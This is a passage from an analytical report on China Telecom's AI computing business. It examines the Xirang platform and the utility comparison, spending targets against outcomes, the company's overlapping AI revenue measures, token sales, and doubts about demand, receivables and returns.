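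China Telecom promises affordable computing power but doesn't specify a price. Xirang can search for a supplier by cost, which implies that prices vary with the site, the chip and the owner. Tianyi Cloud could publish a full price list, as cloud companies often do, and still be free to change it. The government's action plan on computing interconnection also describes the system as led by the market and promoted by the state, which is evidence against regulated tariffs. The state can instead make compute affordable by subsidising users, without any change in what the supplier charges. Hohhot, for example, has set aside 50 million yuan a year for "computing vouchers", which generally pay part of a user's bill.

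A duty to serve would matter most when all the computing capacity is in use. China Telecom's results announcements describe what it can supply, but they don't commit it to accept every customer or explain who gets priority in a shortage. The company trains its own Xingchen models on its big clusters, so it can compete with its customers for the same processors. Its annual report summary uses the term "universal service" in a passage about rural development and the digital divide, not computing.

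Interconnection is the strongest part of the utility claim. The joint platform of 2023 linked Tianyi Cloud with its competitors Huawei Cloud and Alibaba Cloud, and by early 2025 Xirang had 50 computing partners. In May 2024, Tianyi Cloud became one of the first members of a national group on interconnection standards. Under its action plan, the government aimed to have a fairly complete set of standards and to link the leading companies' public computing resources by 2026, and to standardise connections across most of the country's public compute by 2028. If that works, customers should find it easier to change supplier, and Xirang may become one of several ways into a shared network.

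China Telecom currently runs the booking system and owns about half of the capacity on it. When a customer asks Xirang for the best overall match, the company has a commercial reason to prefer its own machines, and the customer can't easily check whether it has done so. Many countries handle a similar conflict in electricity by separating the grid operator from the companies that generate the power. China Telecom could partly address the conflict by publishing the rules Xirang uses to rank suppliers and letting an outside body audit the results.

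## What did China Telecom promise, and what did it deliver?

China Telecom set very few numerical targets for AI in 2024 and 2025, and those were for spending. For 2025, it planned to cut capital spending by 11% to 83.6 billion yuan (IEEE Techblog, *China’s state owned telcos slash CAPEX to the lowest in decades!*) and raise its investment in computing power by 22% (Zhitong Finance, 2025). In its official April 2025 plan, China Telecom discussed AI only in general terms, and its only forward-looking figure was for dividends.

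| Item | Target | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Capital spending, 2025 | 83.6 billion yuan | 80.4 billion yuan |
| Compute investment, 2025 | up 22% | about 20 billion yuan, growth unclear |
| Own intelligent compute | none | 35 EFLOPS at the end of 2024, 46 a year later |
| Industry models | none | over 50 in March 2025, over 110 a year later |
| Industry customers | none | over 10,000 in March 2025, over 37,000 a year later |
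| Compute for research users | none | no quantity reported |
| Share of profit paid as dividends | 75% or more within three years from 2024 | 75% for 2025 |

China Telecom was trying to cut costs, so spending 3.2 billion yuan less than planned in 2025 was hardly a failure. Caixin's *China Telecom to Boost AI Spending Amid Capex Cut and Slowing Growth* (2026) puts compute at 25% of that year's spending, or about 20 billion yuan. The announcement of the 2024 results gives no comparable amount for compute, so the 22% increase can't be checked against it. It also doesn't give the amount of compute that research customers used or would get.

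Management also told investors to expect good growth in revenue and profit in 2025 and rapid growth in AI revenue, again without giving percentages. AI revenue grew quickly over the full year. But total revenue rose by only 0.1% and net profit by 0.5%, and both missed Bloomberg's estimates, according to Wallstreetcn (2026).

China Mobile was more specific. On 11 October 2025 it promised to double its AI investment and pass 100 EFLOPS of intelligent compute by the end of 2028, according to Taibo's *China Mobile* (2025). It also said it would explore building a cluster of 100,000 processors. The report gives neither a base year for the doubling nor the numerical precision at which the EFLOPS are measured, so China Mobile has some room for interpretation. Outsiders will still be able to check in 2029 whether it met its targets. China Telecom can present any increase in its totals as progress,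 because it never said how large the increase should be.

### Capital spending

China Telecom's capital spending fell from 98.8 billion yuan in 2023 to 93.5 billion in 2024 and 80.4 billion in 2025, according to its *Report of the Directors*. The company plans to spend 73 billion in 2026. IEEE Techblog attributes the cuts at all three big operators partly to the end of the main 5G build-out, which had taken up much of their budgets, so the cuts don't mean that China Telecom is retreating from AI.

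The 2026 plan raises compute investment by 26%, to 35% of the total, and cuts spending on traditional networks, also by 26%, to 41%. That adds about 5.5 billion yuan for compute and takes about 11 billion from networks, so only about half of the network savings go to compute. China Mobile also planned to shift money from networks to computing in 2026, but with a much larger budget of 136.6 billion yuan, according to Yicai's *China's Big Three Telcos Shift Spending Focus to Computing Power*.

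In the first half of 2026 China Telecom spent 32.4 billion yuan, or 44% of its plan for the year. Investment in the "computing network" rose by 97% and made up nearly half of the total, according to a summary of brokers' notes on the financial site CFi (2026). If this category matches "compute" in the plan, the company had spent about three fifths of its compute budget by June. Its own computing capacity grew by 24.8 EFLOPS in those six months, compared with 11 in all of 2025.

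### Cloud and AI revenue

Tianyi Cloud's revenue grew by 67.9% in 2023, 17.1% in 2024 and 6% in 2025. Growth rates tend to fall as a business gets bigger, but Tianyi Cloud also added less revenue each year. Calculated from these rates, the increases were about 39 billion yuan in 2023, 17 billion in 2024 and 7 billion in 2025. China Telecom nevertheless said in its 2025 results that its "strategic emerging businesses", which include the cloud, "continued to maintain rapid growth". Cloud growth rose slightly to 7.8% in the first half of 2026.

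AI revenue looks better at first. China Telecom's "intelligent revenue", meaning sales of AI and intelligent computing services to customers, rose from 8.9 billion yuan in 2024 to 12.3 billion in 2025, an increase of 38%. But nearly all of that growth came in the first half of the year, when China Telecom reported 6.3 billion, up 89.4%. The second half can be worked out from these figures:

1. Revenue in the first half of 2024 was 6.3 ÷ 1.894, or about 3.3 billion.
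2. That leaves 8.9 − 3.3, or about 5.6 billion, for the second half of 2024.
3. The second half of 2025 brought in 12.3 − 6.3, or 6.0 billion.

Growth in the second half was therefore about 8%. The published figures are rounded, so the true rate could be from about 5% to 10%, but growth slowed sharply. Revenue was also lower in the second half of 2025 than in the first. The rush to install DeepSeek's models in early 2025 may have brought some orders forward, but the company's figures don't show whether it did. For the whole year, intelligent revenue was 2.5% of the company's service revenue of 485.4 billion yuan.

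It is easy to misread the 2026 figures because China Telecom now uses other measures with very similar names:

| Measure | What it covers | Latest figure | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligent revenue | AI and intelligent computing services | 12.3 billion yuan in 2025 | 38% |
| Intelligence Business | computing power, platforms, data, models and intelligent applications | 46.2 billion yuan in January–September 2026 | 7.1% in the first half |
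| Intelligent services revenue | no published definition in reports of the figure | over 8 billion yuan in January–October 2026 | over 70% |

The first two measures share a Chinese name, 智能收入, but the second is much broader. Comparing 12.3 billion yuan for 2025 on the first measure with 46.2 billion for nine months of 2026 on the second would therefore greatly overstate the growth in AI revenue. China Telecom reported 31.1 billion yuan on the second measure in the first half of 2026, up 7.1%, which implies about 29 billion a year earlier. Intelligent revenue, the first measure, was only 6.3 billion in that earlier period.

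"Intelligent services revenue" appears to be narrower than either. Ke Ruiwen announced the figure on 4 December 2026, and 财新网's *中国电信前10月智能服务收入超80亿元 将建设GW级算力园区* (2026) reported it alongside the 46.2 billion. If 8 billion yuan is 70% more than a year earlier, the figure for the first ten months of 2025 was about 4.7 billion. Intelligent revenue had already reached 6.3 billion by June 2025, so the two measures can't be the same. The 70% probably reflects real growth in some part of the AI business, but it doesn't show that the slowdown of late 2025 has ended.

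DoNews reported a 39.4% rise in "intelligent revenue" for the first quarter of 2026. If that figure uses the 2025 definition, the old measure grew again. Revenue from the broader Intelligence Business then fell slightly, to about 15.1 billion yuan in the third quarter according to China National Radio, from a quarterly average of nearly 15.6 billion in the first half.

### Selling tokens

In March 2026 China Telecom announced that token services would be its main line of business. AI providers usually charge by the number of tokens a model reads and writes, much as a phone company charges for data. On 17 May the company launched trial token packages for developers, individuals and business partners, which came with connectivity and security services. According to the Securities Times, Ke told a forum in July that selling tokens essentially meant providing AI services to customers. That definition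 is so broad that it would cover much of what the company was already selling.

China Telecom handled more than 120 trillion tokens in October 2026, a fifteenfold increase since the start of the year, according to the National Business Daily report *中国电信董事长柯瑞文：10月Token调用规模超120万亿* (杨, 2026). TeleAgent, the company's office agent, had just over 300,000 registered users in July and used 200 billion tokens a day. By December it had more than 3 million users and used over 3 trillion tokens a day, according to *中国电信智能服务收入突破80亿元，同比增长70%以上* (钛媒体, 2026).

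In September TeleAgent had over 1.5 million users, but only a little over 200,000 of them, or about one in seven, used it on a typical day, according to China Daily's *AI-powered computing, connectivity in focus* (2026). The number of users could also grow without people choosing the product. 财新网 reports that China Telecom plans to make a connection to its own agent a condition for selling phones and other devices on a large scale.

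The number of tokens is also a poor measure of how much useful work a customer gets. In June 2026, National Business Daily ran a headline about developers calling the operators' cheap packages unaffordable. According to the headline, 15 yuan bought several million tokens, but a single "hello" could use up 50,000. This can happen because an agent may send its instructions, list of tools and the earlier conversation to the model with every message. At that rate, a million tokens would last for 20 messages.

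The same price allows a rough estimate of token revenue. If "several million" means three to nine million, a million tokens cost about 1.7 to 5 yuan, and October's 120 trillion tokens would bring in 200 to 600 million yuan. The actual figure could be well below this range, since large customers usually pay less and some of the use may be free or internal. It could also be higher if customers mostly used expensive models. Even 600 million yuan would be only about 1.5% of the roughly 40 billion yuan that China Telecom's main businesses bring in each month, so token revenue would have to grow many times over to make up for slowing sales elsewhere.

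### Doubts about demand and returns

China Telecom's profits fell in 2026, though AI was probably not the main reason. *中国电信：2026年第三季度净利润66.2亿元* (杨, 2026) reports that net profit for the first nine months fell 14.8% to 26.2 billion yuan, and that third-quarter profit fell by about the same percentage. On 1 January the government had raised value-added tax on mobile data, text messages and broadband from 6% to 9%. If customers pay the same price as before, this reduces the company's revenue from these services by about 2.8%. China Telecom says its first-half profit grew excluding this change.

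In April 2026 analysts at Huatai Securities expected AI to speed up growth in China Telecom's digital services, but not to restore the company's profits within three years. They forecast that net profit would fall 15.6% in 2026 and recover to only 30.6 billion yuan by 2028, below the 33.2 billion earned in 2025. They still recommended buying the shares.

Unpaid bills are another reason for caution. China Telecom's accounts receivable (money customers owe, less expected losses) rose 65%, from 32.2 billion yuan at the end of 2023 to 53.1 billion at the end of 2025, while operating revenue grew by only about 3%. Receivables reached 71.8 billion yuan in June 2026, although some of that rise may be seasonal. The accounts don't show which products the unpaid bills are for, but local governments buy many of the company's AI systems, so some of the reported AI revenue may be slow to arrive as cash.

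Ke has responded to doubts about returns by saying that AI data centres will be the company's major source of future revenue and profit. In March 2026 he said that more than 20 high-power projects were in place, according to AASTOCKS's *CHINA TELECOM Guides 9.2% Drop in Capex This Yr*. China Telecom plans to build capacity "moderately" ahead of demand, which will leave it with idle machines if the demand doesn't come. Its data-centre revenue has grown modestly, from 33 billion yuan in 2024 to 34.5 billion in 2025, and by 9.3% in the first half of 2026.

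The company has stronger evidence of demand for its AI processors. In August 2026 China Telecom reported that 94% of its intelligent compute was in use and that revenue from intelligent computing had risen by 95%. But it doesn't explain how it measures use, so the 94% might include processors that customers have rented but left idle. Training its own Xingchen models could also raise the figure without bringing in any revenue.

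High use doesn't prove that the investment is profitable either, because prices could be too low to cover the cost of chips and electricity. China Telecom treats its whole business as one segment in its accounts, so it reports no separate profit for cloud or AI. Investors therefore can't tell what return it earned on the roughly 20 billion yuan it spent on compute in 2025.
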